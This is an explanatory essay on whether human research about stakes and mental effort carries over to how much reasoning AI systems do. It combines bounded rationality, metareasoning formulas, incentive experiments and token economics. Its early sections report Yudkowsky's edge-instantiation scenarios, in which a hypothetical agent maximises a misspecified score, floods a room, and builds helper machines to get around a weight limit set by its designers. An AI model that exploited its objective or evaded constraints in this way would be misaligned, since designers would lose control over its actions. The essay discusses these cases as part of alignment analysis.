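# Do human findings on incentives and effort apply to trained AI systems?

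## Why would findings about people be applied to AI search?

Psychologists and economists study how incentives affect the effort people put into decisions, usually by paying some participants more than others for a right answer. The better-paid participants tend to think longer but gain little accuracy, and sometimes they do worse. The same question now arises for AI systems because some of them also vary how long they work on a problem before answering. AI safety researchers disagree about what happens when such a system works very hard on a goal that its designers stated badly. Part of the disagreement is about whether the system will stop searching early, as people do, because searching takes time and effort.

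Bounded rationality links the study of people to AI search. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s for decision-makers who cannot examine every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his aim of describing behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity of "organisms, including man". Such an agent satisfices, which means it takes an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Simon's phrase covers only organisms, but computer scientists have since extended the idea to machines. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies satisficing to both human and artificial agents because both have limited information, time and computation.

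### Extreme solutions

In *Edge instantiation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes a worry about strong search. Suppose designers write a score that seems to capture what they want, and an agent looks for the plan with the highest score. Yudkowsky argues that, for most scores people know how to write, this plan is an extreme solution, one that lies at an edge of the space of possible plans, looks bizarre to the designers, and scores very highly in a way they did not intend.

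Yudkowsky's example starts from the researcher Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures. An agent that maximises the number of smiles does best by making each one as small as possible, because the score does not depend on size, and it ends up filling the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extreme values, so the bad result is systematic, whereas ambiguity in the instruction alone would produce only an occasional odd reading.

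Another case in *edge instantiation* follows designers' attempts to fix an agent's behaviour. The agent has to fill a cauldron, and because its score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to move the water. (A companion page, *nearest unblocked*, explains that when one bad plan is banned, the next-best plan may be a similar one that the ban doesn't cover.) The designers then cap the score at 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building helpers that refill the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong. This further planning gains only 0.09 percentage points, so an agent that had to give something up to plan further might not bother.

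### The objection from costly search

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a maximiser would choose, but critics reply that no physical agent is a maximiser. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that maximising a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) is computationally intractable, so every real goal-directed thing, including people, falls short of it. Grace places real agents on a rough spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a system that funds research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

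In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler based the objection mainly on the computing resources that planning uses. He argued that if developers penalise computation heavily enough when they optimise a system for a task, they remove its capacity for planning beyond that task, and with it much of the scope for perverse plans. Developers choose the size of the penalty, which need not match the market price of computing, and a small penalty gives little protection.

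Francis Heylighen makes a more sweeping version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). Heylighen argues that an open-ended goal, such as removing every possible obstacle to making paperclips, leaves so many options that an agent could not examine them all even if it used every particle in the universe. Reasoning also has diminishing returns in decisions about markets, societies or the weather, because reliable information runs out. An agent therefore cannot find the exact maximum by exhaustive search, but a limited search could still reach a strange plan, and Heylighen grants that pressure to maximise a single measure leads systems to exploit loopholes in it. Heylighen's case against such plans relies on a separate premise, that language models build plans from steps that seem plausible in the light of human writing. On that premise, a plan to feed people into the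 paperclip factory never comes up.

Stopping a search early protects people only if ordinary plans tend to turn up before strange ones. Yudkowsky considers an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility above 0.999. Flooding the room and pouring in four buckets both pass that test, so the agent could stop at either. Yudkowsky agrees that the amount of search matters. An agent with few options may find no way to produce smiles except by pleasing people, and may discover molecular smiles only once it can search more widely.

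The objection thus needs a prediction about how much real agents search when a better result is worth more to them, and humans are the bounded agents scientists have studied most. Resource-rational analysis, a school of psychology, makes it tempting to compare humans with AI systems. As *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it, researchers in this school treat human limits as constraints in an optimisation problem and ask how best to use a limited mind. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes the cost-benefit rule that such studies use to explain human thought and applies it to language models.

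People and AI systems may behave differently even if they follow the same rule. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) quotes a definition under which an agent is bounded-optimal if its program solves "the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture". Brains and data centres have different architectures, so the best program for one may be a poor guide to the best program for the other.

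### When one more step is worth its cost

The rule comes from the theory of rational metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and, independently, the statistician I. J. Good, who had chess in mind, proposed choosing computations by how much they can be expected to improve the decision. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a formal theory and used it to control search in a program that played Othello. They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a penalty for carrying it out. The agent keeps thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

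For a task that either succeeds or fails, the one-step version of the rule fits on a line. Let S be the stakes (what success is worth to whoever bears the result), Δp the expected gain in the probability of success from one more step, and c the cost of that step in the same units as S. The agent continues while

S × Δp > c

Suppose an agent would succeed half the time if it acted immediately. Each step of thinking costs $1 and halves the remaining chance of failure.

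| Step | Gain in chance of success (percentage points) | Value if success is worth $20 | Value if success is worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 12.5 | $2.50 | $25.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | $1.25 | $12.50 |
| 4 | 3.13 | $0.63 | $6.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | $0.31 | $3.13 |
| 6 | 0.78 | $0.16 | $1.56 |
| 7 | 0.39 | $0.08 | $0.78 |

Raising the stakes from $20 to $200 doubles the agent's steps from three to six and raises its success rate from 93.75 per cent to about 99.2 per cent. The stakes elasticity, meaning the percentage change in effort for a one per cent change in stakes, averages about 0.3 over this range. A rational agent may therefore think much longer for a small gain, so the same pattern in people is not by itself a sign of irrationality.

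If the stakes stay at $20 and the price of a step falls to ten cents, the agent again takes six steps, because the rule depends only on the ratio of stakes to cost. Cheaper computation therefore has the same effect as higher stakes, and the objection that search is costly weakens as the price falls.

The penalty for delay can also rise with the stakes. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) works through a case in which thought improves an answer at a rate of 0.1 per second and delay carries a penalty of 0.04 per second. The ideal time to think is 9.16 seconds. If the penalty doubles, the ideal time falls to a little over two seconds. Someone who thinks less in an emergency may therefore be thinking for the ideal length of time.

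The one-step version tends to stop too early. A single further step may be unable to change the agent's choice, which makes its value zero, even when ten steps together could. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the ideal policy also continues, so the rule never continues when it should stop. They also prove that the ideal policy's average number of steps cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If perfect information would guarantee success in the example above, it is worth $10 when the stakes are $20, so the limit is an average of ten steps, rising to a hundred when the stakes are $200.

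No practical agent can be expected to follow the ideal policy exactly. Tuisov (2026) notes in *Search as Computation Allocation* that working out the ideal allocation of computation is generally as hard as solving the original problem. People and machines therefore have to use approximations, and they may have arrived at very different ones.

### How a reasoning model searches

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. That reasoning may follow one approach, abandon it and begin another, which makes it a kind of search in text. The number of reasoning tokens is a rough measure of the model's effort.

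Developers train this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or coding tasks. The program gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This strengthens habits of reasoning that lead to reward, including habits about when to stop. Drexler stresses in a Future of Humanity Institute report that the reward shapes behaviour during training and plays no part in performance afterwards. A trained model therefore ordinarily gets nothing for its answer, whereas a person in an experiment expects to be paid.

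After training, there are three common ways to make such a system search more:

- Longer reasoning: the model writes more tokens before it answers.
- More samples: the model makes several independent attempts, and a vote or a scoring program picks one.
- More agents: several copies of a model, often with tools such as a web browser, divide the task or work on it in parallel.

How long a model reasons depends mostly on its training, although many products have an effort setting that lets the user ask for more or less. The number of samples or agents is more often set by the user or the software around the model. An AI system may therefore have several stopping rules, some of them outside the model. Sampling many attempts and using a scoring program to pick the winner comes closest to Yudkowsky's picture, because more attempts are likely to raise the winning score but also give errors in the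 scoring more chance to decide which attempt wins.

The theory also fits less well when agents act in the world. Tuisov limits the formal model to computations that matter only through the final decision and their own cost. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses the cost-benefit rule for an agent that operates graphical interfaces. It acknowledges that such an agent may have to act to gather information, and that a tool may carry out actions as well as return information. A step of search can therefore have consequences before the search is over.

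### From stakes to solutions

An inference from human experiments to extreme solutions in AI has to pass through three links, and each needs its own evidence.

The worked example has a link from stakes to effort built in, so the agent searches more when success is worth more. A trained model has this link only if training or the user has created it.

Effort must also improve performance. The example assumed that every step helps, but a real step may add nothing or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The benefit of an extra minute of thought for a person may also differ from the benefit of another thousand tokens for an AI system.

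The remaining step is to link performance to the kind of solution found. A higher score is a better result if the score matches what its designers wanted, but otherwise the higher-scoring plan may be the extreme one. Experiments that pay people for right answers provide little evidence about this, because the experimenter has already decided what counts as right.

"Stakes" can also mean three different things when a machine does the work. *Learning to select computations* (2017) discusses deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, where evacuation is expensive and so is leaving people in a city that the storm then damages. Suppose an emergency agency gives that decision to a reasoning model. The stated stakes are what the prompt tells the model, which may include that thousands of lives depend on the answer. The trained stakes are the size of the reward for a task during training,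 and a problem of this sort may have earned the same single point as a piece of school arithmetic. The agency has its own stakes, because it pays for the computing and is responsible for the result.

In a typical experiment on people, the same person is told what the answer is worth, receives the money and does the tiring work, so S and c belong to one agent. With the evacuation model, they no longer belong to the same agent. "Higher stakes lead to more search" could mean that the model reasons longer when its prompt mentions lives, that larger rewards in training produce longer reasoning, or that the agency buys more samples for a storm than for a staff rota. The human findings can directly support only the last claim, because a person still decides how much search to pay for.

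## How do people respond when more is at stake?

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler summed up a common reply to experiments that show errors in human judgement: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." People who give this reply assume that higher stakes lead to more effort and that more effort leads to better answers. Experimenters can test both assumptions by recording how long people think and how often they are right.

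### A month's income for a right answer

In 2019, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*) took up Thaler's question with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay bonuses that were large relative to the students' incomes. The standard bonus for a right answer was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), in line with normal laboratory pay. The high bonus was 100 times as much, 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The students also answered some questions for no bonus.

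The questions tested four well-known biases:

- Base-rate neglect: people ignore how common something is when they judge its probability. In one question, 1 per cent of the women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Only about 7.8 per cent of women with a positive result have cancer, but most people's answers are much higher.
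- Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. The students used their phone number and birth year to generate a number near 20 or near 80. They then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to reach Jupiter from the Sun, and gave their own estimate.
- Failure of contingent thinking: people overlook the cases that could prove a rule false. In the Wason selection task, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the rule is that every even-numbered card is green on the other side. Only the 8 and the brown card can expose an exception.
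- Intuitive reasoning: people settle for the first answer that comes to mind. In the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

The base-rate and Wason questions each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one, bringing the total to six tasks. The intuitive base-rate version used counts of women instead of percentages, and the intuitive Wason version used drinkers in a bar instead of cards. Each student first answered two questions on one bias for no bonus, then two on another bias for either the standard or the high bonus. The bonus size was randomized by session, so the comparison between the two bonuses is sound. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the no-bonus questions always came first.

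The headline 40 per cent rise in response time is from the standard bonus to the high one. The exact average increase was 39 per cent, or 72 seconds a question. Response times were almost identical with the standard bonus and with no bonus.

| Task | Time with standard bonus (seconds) | Extra time with high bonus | Right answers with standard bonus | Change with high bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
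| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Wason task, abstract | 175 | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 106 | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |
| Anchoring | 98 | 24% | (measured by the anchor's pull) | no clear change in pull |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract tasks, but could not rule out gains of up to 14 or 18 points on the intuitive versions. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task.

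The anchoring result counts against one resource-rational theory, in which people adjust their estimate away from the anchor until further adjustment isn't worth the effort. Under this theory, higher pay should weaken the anchor. When paid more, the students spent about a quarter longer on these questions, but each extra point in the anchor still moved their estimates by about half a point.

There is little sign that these students were unusual or doubted they would be paid. Without a bonus, they got 34 per cent of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions right, compared with 36 per cent in a collection of 118 studies, mostly from the United States and Europe. About two-thirds later recalled the exact bonus, and the results hardly change if the analysis includes only answers for which the student recalled it correctly.

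Enke and colleagues also asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results, based on the unpaid scores and times. On average, these forecasters expected performance to rise by 25 per cent with the standard bonus and by another 25 per cent with the high one. They correctly expected the biases to persist, but when a forecast missed the actual result by more than the margin of error, it was too optimistic nine times out of ten. They also greatly overestimated how much longer students would think, forecasting an increase of about 25 per cent with the standard bonus and another 40 to 60 per cent with the high one. Their performance forecasts were least accurate for anchoring and the two abstract tasks.

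### An elasticity of about 0.07

The stakes rose a hundredfold and response time rose by a factor of about 1.4, so the stakes elasticity is

ln 1.4 / ln 100 ≈ 0.07

At that rate, doubling the stakes lengthens thinking by about 5 per cent. The rate ranges from 0.05 for anchoring to 0.09 for the intuitive base-rate questions. By comparison, the rational agent in the earlier worked example would triple its steps, from three to nine, if the value of success rose from $20 to $2,000.

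A low elasticity can be sensible if thinking achieves little, but in this experiment more thinking may have been well worth the time. Students who spent an extra minute on a question were about one percentage point more likely to get it right. If the extra minute caused the improvement, it earned them about 65 cents on average with the high bonus, given that only one of the two questions counted for payment. At that rate, they would make a month's income in about three hours. Yet none of them used all of the 100 minutes they had for the experiment.

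Judging by those figures, many students stopped too early, but the correlation may not be causal, since careful students may both take longer and know more. Enke and colleagues could not tell whether students stopped because thinking takes effort, because they were overconfident, or because they believed more thought would not help. Students reported almost the same confidence in their answers whichever bonus they were offered.

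The elasticity is also calculated as if money were the only thing at stake. Suppose being right was worth $10 to a student for its own sake. The total stakes would then have risen about twelvefold, from $11.30 to $140, and the elasticity would be 0.13. Such a motive would also explain why the standard bonus made no difference to response times, since $1.30 adds little to $10.

Response time is only a proxy for effort, because people can concentrate harder without taking longer. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, describe a 1968 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people heard four digits and repeated them back, adding 0 or 1 to each. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the participants' pupils widened more when the pay was higher. Accuracy did not rise, because people already got 88 per cent right when the pay was low. The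 Nairobi students may likewise have concentrated harder in ways that response times don't capture.

### Thinking time in games

People can even reason more steps ahead in less time. In *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020) had 128 students in Cologne play a game with ten boxes in a row, each holding a known number of points that rose from left to right up to 20. Two players each picked a box and received its points, and a player who picked the box immediately to the left of the other player's also won a bonus. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent takes the 20. Someone who expects the opponent to take the 20 picks the box to its left, and someone who expects that choice goes one box further left, so the choice suggests how many steps of reasoning a player took.

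When the researchers raised the bonus from 20 to 40 points, the students' average rose from 1.51 to 1.71 steps, but they decided about 2.4 seconds faster in a game that took them about ten seconds. In a variant where every box except the rightmost held the same amount, the larger bonus again led to slightly more steps, and this time decisions took 1.9 seconds longer.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier explain this by splitting total time into the number of steps and the time each step takes. A larger bonus makes another step worth taking, but it also makes each step quicker, because people decide faster when one option is clearly better than another, so total time can rise or fall. The explanation fits both variants but does not predict which will speed up, and the direct evidence for quicker steps is borderline in the first variant and absent in the second. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020)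 later reanalysed the same data, including two further variants of the game, in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*. They found that the larger bonus lengthened decisions in five of the eight versions, shortened them in two and made no difference in one.

In a game, a well-paid player may think harder for the money or because the opponent is also well paid and likely to play better. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves separated these two reasons in an online experiment with about 1,700 American adults, who each played a game once. They varied the two players' prizes independently and told each player both. Points in the game gave a player a chance of winning a larger prize, either $22 or $2.50, instead of $2. The player's choices therefore affected the chance of winning an extra $20 or an extra 50 cents, a 40-fold difference.

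A higher prize of their own made players take 40 to 45 per cent longer, an elasticity of about 0.10. When their opponent's prize was raised, they took no longer in the simpler of two games but almost 20 per cent longer in the harder one.

Each game offered four actions. A player could find the solution by striking out any action that was worse than another whatever the opponent did, then repeating this with the remaining actions. The simpler game took two rounds and the harder game took three. In the simpler game, the higher prize made people 20 percentage points more likely to choose the solution. In the harder game, it didn't change how often people chose the solution, but it made them 5 percentage points less likely to choose an action that was bad whatever the opponent did.

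Extra pay also improved play in the harder game, where the solution was not the best choice against real opponents. Given the payoffs and the choices people made when everyone had the low prize, the solution would have earned an average of about 34 points, and the action one step short of it about 48. Better-paid players moved towards that action, and the share who chose the best reply to real opponents rose by 13 percentage points. In both games, extra pay improved play by more than it improved answers in Nairobi.

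### Searching through cards

The experiments so far measured thinking about information people already had. An AI system's search often involves generating or gathering new options, and Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) studied something closer to that in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*. They gave students in Basel six pairs of card decks on a computer. In one pair, the first deck always gave 3 points, while the second gave 4 points in 80 per cent of draws and nothing otherwise. The students could learn this only by drawing cards, and they could draw as many as they liked for free before choosing a deck for a final draw that paid money.

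When a point was worth 0.05 Swiss francs (about 4 US cents), students drew a median of 11 cards per problem. Another group drew 33 when a point was worth ten times as much. The elasticity is ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48, more than six times the Nairobi figure.

Some of this increase may not be due to the higher pay. Hau and colleagues compared two separate studies and did not randomly assign students to pay levels. After each problem, the better-paid group also had to estimate how often each outcome had come up, which may have encouraged them to draw more cards.

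The extra cards gave students a better picture of the decks. The share of problems in which they never saw the rare outcome fell from half with low pay to a quarter with high pay. The typical gap between the frequencies they saw and the true probabilities fell from 10.9 to 5.0 percentage points. Their choices improved less. Averaged over the six problems, the share who chose the deck with the higher expected payoff rose from 36 to about 44 per cent. In a third study, Hau and colleagues made students draw 100 cards at the higher pay level, and the share rose only to 51 per cent.

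The students who stopped early were not necessarily careless. One student in the low-paid group stopped after seven cards, and judging by those cards, the difference between the decks was worth about 1.3 US cents. But the students always knew how to search further, by pressing a key for another card. A student stuck on the Wason task has no such obvious next step, which may be one reason the two elasticities differ so much.

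| Experiment | Rise in stakes | Change in effort | Stakes elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enke and colleagues | 100 times | 39% more time | 0.07 |
| Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves | 40 times | 40–45% more time | 0.10 |
| Hau and colleagues | 10 times | 3 times as many cards | 0.48 |
| Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, rising boxes | 2 times | about a fifth less time | about −0.4 |
| Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, equal boxes | 2 times | about a fifth more time | about 0.3 |

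These figures cover different ranges of pay and different measures of effort, so they are not estimates of a single human elasticity. Anyone comparing the human response to stakes with an AI system's has to choose a task first, and that choice can change the answer severalfold.

### Why effort fails without the right method

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied pay for performance, and most often found no effect on average performance. They included studies they already knew of and every relevant article published in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998. They did not pool the data, so they may have missed small effects. Introducing pay made a difference more often than increasing it. They saw little reason to expect much from very large incentives, and this view was closer to the later result in Nairobi than most of the forecasts Enke and colleagues collected.

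Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by comparing thinking to factory production, with effort as the labour and a person's knowledge, skills and methods as the capital. How much of each is needed depends on the task. Higher pay can increase a person's effort within an hour, but it usually can't increase their capital that quickly.

One of their examples is finding the cheapest route through a network of towns. Suppose there are ten stages between the start and the destination, with three towns at each stage and a road from every town to each town at the next stage. Listing every route would mean comparing 59,049 of them, but a person who knows to work backwards from the destination, noting the cheapest way onward from each town, has to consider each of the 87 roads only once. No realistic bonus would make up for not knowing this method.

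When people already know how to do a task, more effort tends to improve their results. In a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe, people studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned 10 cents for each item they got right, with a further $5 for the best performers, worked about three minutes longer than those on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group, because searching memory for longer brings up more. The difference was smaller when they only had to recognise the items in a list, with 16.3 right compared with 15.8.

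The same pay can also help some people and not others. Awasthi and Pratt (1990) offered $2.42 for each judgement problem solved correctly, and people spent 5.7 minutes on the task instead of 4.2. The share making errors fell only from 46 to 41 per cent. But it fell from 44 to 21 per cent among people who scored highly on a test of perceptual differentiation, which Camerer and Hogarth treat as one measure of intelligence, while the others did not improve.

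This account fits the Nairobi results well. Someone who says that the ball costs 10 shillings can find the mistake by checking, because the bat would then cost 110 and the two together 120. A little more care is enough, and this was the only task in which the high bonus clearly helped. A wrong answer to the cancer question can't be caught this way. A student who doesn't know how to combine the base rate with the test's accuracy can spend another two minutes on it and reach the same answer. Enke and colleagues conclude that such problems require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort.

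Extra effort can also lead people away from a good method. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people predicted from students' grades which of them had won honours. They had a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time, and the experimenters warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used it and got 66 per cent right. Participants who earned 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63 per cent. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many findings of this kind need replication. (Very high pay may also harm performance through nerves, which is a separate mechanism.)

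Higher pay often makes answers less scattered, even when the average stays the same. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that it mainly removes outliers produced by people who were not paying attention. Extreme solutions come from searching hard for a high score rather than from carelessness, so this finding does not show that high stakes keep people away from them.

Better methods can improve performance more than higher pay does. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of practice at an experimental task improves performance roughly as much as at least tripling the pay. In some bargaining games, telling people to reason backwards from the final round changed how they played. Outside the laboratory, high stakes may lead people to learn better methods, because someone with months to prepare for an important decision can take a class, practise or ask an expert. The Nairobi students had at most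 100 minutes and only the methods they already knew, so the elasticity of 0.07 measures how much longer people think in a single sitting and leaves out what they might learn to do if the stakes stayed high.

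## What does thinking cost a person, and what does it cost a machine?

None of the students in Nairobi used all the time they had, even with a month's income at stake. Staying longer would have cost them no money, so if a cost held them back, it was the effort of thinking or the loss of whatever else they could have been doing. Psychologists have several theories of what makes effort costly, with different implications for whether a machine could face anything similar.

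### Why mental effort is costly

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, start from cognitive control, the ability to pursue a goal despite distraction or a strong habit. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which someone sees a word such as GREEN in red letters and has to name the colour of the letters. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. The brain has to settle which task to apply control to and how strongly. On this theory, it gives each combination of task and strength an expected value:

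Expected value of control = Σ (probability of an outcome × value of that outcome) − cost of control

Stronger control costs more. The value of an outcome includes the immediate reward and, at a discount, any later rewards that further control could earn. The brain picks the combination with the highest total.

This resembles the rule for rational metareasoning, except that it sets the strength of control instead of the number of search steps. Higher pay raises the payoff from every level of control and leaves the cost unchanged, so the best level goes up. The best level also depends on whether trying harder makes any difference. In two experiments, *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* found that people performed best when they expected both a larger reward and a closer link between their effort and their chance of getting it. A student who saw no way forward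 on the cancer question may therefore have had good reason to stop, whatever the bonus.

Shenhav and colleagues assume that control has a cost but leave open where the cost comes from. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that it comes from giving up the next-best use of the mental processes that handle demanding work, which can serve only a few tasks at a time. In this account, the feeling of effort reflects the mind's estimate of that loss and prompts people to switch to something else. The paper offers this as an alternative to the theory that thinking drains a physical resource.

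*Feeling the force* explains that daydreaming is one such alternative use, always available and immediately rewarding. An easy task leaves some room for it and a hard one leaves less, so a person gives up more to do the hard task. If the reward for a task is fixed, the longer the task lasts, the more the person gives up for the same reward. The opportunity-cost model predicts that people will then feel tired and reduce their effort, even though they haven't run out of any resource.

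A simpler view is that people dislike mental effort in itself. Kool and Botvinick (2014) describe exerting control as intrinsically costly or aversive, and compare decisions about mental work to a worker's choice between labour and leisure. Researchers can measure this dislike in money. Someone who chooses $1.50 for an easy task over $2 for a hard one gives up 50 cents to avoid the extra effort. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used choices of this kind in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* and found that the price people put on effort varied with the difficulty of the task, the size of the reward, the person's age and how readily the person generally engages in demanding thought.

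People don't always dislike effort. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that effort can also add value, so that people sometimes find the same result more rewarding because they worked for it. Crossword puzzles, for example, appeal to people partly because they take effort to solve.

These theories can all be partly right, since an unpleasant feeling might be how the brain registers a lost opportunity. According to *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort*, most researchers agree that effort is aversive and stems from a limited capacity for control, but they don't know what causes the limit or why it makes control feel unpleasant. The answer affects what carries over to AI. Any system with limited capacity has opportunity costs, including a data centre, so that part of the human account could apply to AI. A dislike of effort would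 carry over less easily, because paying for tokens would not in itself make a model dislike producing them.

### What a person can't buy more of

*An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines four limits on human effort: the energy a task uses, the appeal of more pleasant activities, the small number of processing units that can do demanding work, and the gradual weakening of those units with continued use. A bonus can outweigh the appeal of other activities, but it can't give someone more processing units or more hours in the day.

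The cost of effort probably also rises as a person does more of it. Someone who works one extra hour on a problem gives up the least valuable part of the evening. By the fifth extra hour, they are losing sleep and thinking less well. A tenfold bonus may persuade them to work the first extra hour but not the fifth.

Organisations can get around some of these limits by hiring. A company with an important problem can give it to fifty people, so comparing one student with a data centre exaggerates the difference between humans and machines. But the company has to find those people, pay them and teach them about the problem. An operator can usually start another copy of a trained model within minutes, and the copy has all the skills of the original.

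### What a machine's thinking costs

Operators usually pay by the token. In autumn 2026, two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #188*). Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.50 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, *AI #189*), and its larger Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 (Xataka, *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*). Switching from Opus to Haiku therefore cuts the price of an output token 40-fold, although Haiku may need more tokens or fail at the task. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between computing capital and tokens, in which a small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a large one that answers at once.

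Longer thinking also delays the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes a little over three minutes to write 10,000 tokens and about five and a half hours to write a million. Running several copies can shorten the wait if they can work on different parts of the problem at the same time. Buyers can also pay for speed, for example through the Ultrafast mode that OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026.

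A standard language model refers back to all the earlier text each time it produces a token, so each token takes more computing and memory as the text gets longer. A very long chain of reasoning therefore costs the provider more per token, even if the customer pays a flat price, whereas ten separate attempts of the same length cost about ten times as much as one. Text also has a maximum length, called the context window, beyond which the software has to drop or summarise earlier material.

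Someone also has to buy the hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. A provider can spread that cost over many customers, so a person with one hard question can rent a large amount of computing for just an hour.

These costs have fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

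The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. Even at that rate, the cost of a given level of machine performance probably changes more in a year than the cost of an hour of a person's concentration.

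### How much thinking should a buyer pay for?

A simple model can show how the shape of these costs affects the response to stakes. Suppose a model's chance of error after n thousand tokens of reasoning is n^(−1/2), so that four times as much reasoning halves the errors. A right answer is worth S, and each thousand tokens costs c. The expected net value is

S × (1 − n^(−1/2)) − c × n

Another thousand tokens adds about (S/2) × n^(−3/2) to the expected value of the answer and costs c. The best n makes the two equal, which gives

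n = (S / 2c)^(2/3)

At a price of $0.01 per thousand tokens, the results are as follows.

| | Stakes of $1 | Stakes of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount of reasoning (tokens) | about 14,000 | about 292,000 |
| Spending on tokens | $0.14 | $2.92 |
| Chance of error | 27% | 5.8% |
| Expected loss from errors | $0.27 | $5.85 |

When the stakes rise 100-fold, the best amount of reasoning rises 21.5-fold, which is a stakes elasticity of two-thirds. Even at the higher stakes, the buyer should accept an error in about one of every 17 attempts, because preventing more errors would cost more than it saved.

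The response is this strong partly because the price per token is flat. If cost instead grew with the square of effort, as it might for someone who is getting tired, each extra unit of effort would cost more than the one before. The best level of effort would then grow with S^(2/5), and the same 100-fold rise in stakes would multiply it by only 6.3.

The benefit of each extra step matters at least as much. In the earlier example, the steps were also equally demanding, but their number only tripled because each step halved the remaining chance of failure, which soon left little to gain.

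| Case | Increase in effort when stakes rise 100-fold | Stakes elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls as n^(−1/2), flat price | 21.5 times | 0.67 |
| Error falls as n^(−1/2), cost grows with the square of effort | 6.3 times | 0.40 |
| Error halves with each step, flat price | 3 times | 0.24 |
| Students in Nairobi | 1.4 times | 0.07 |

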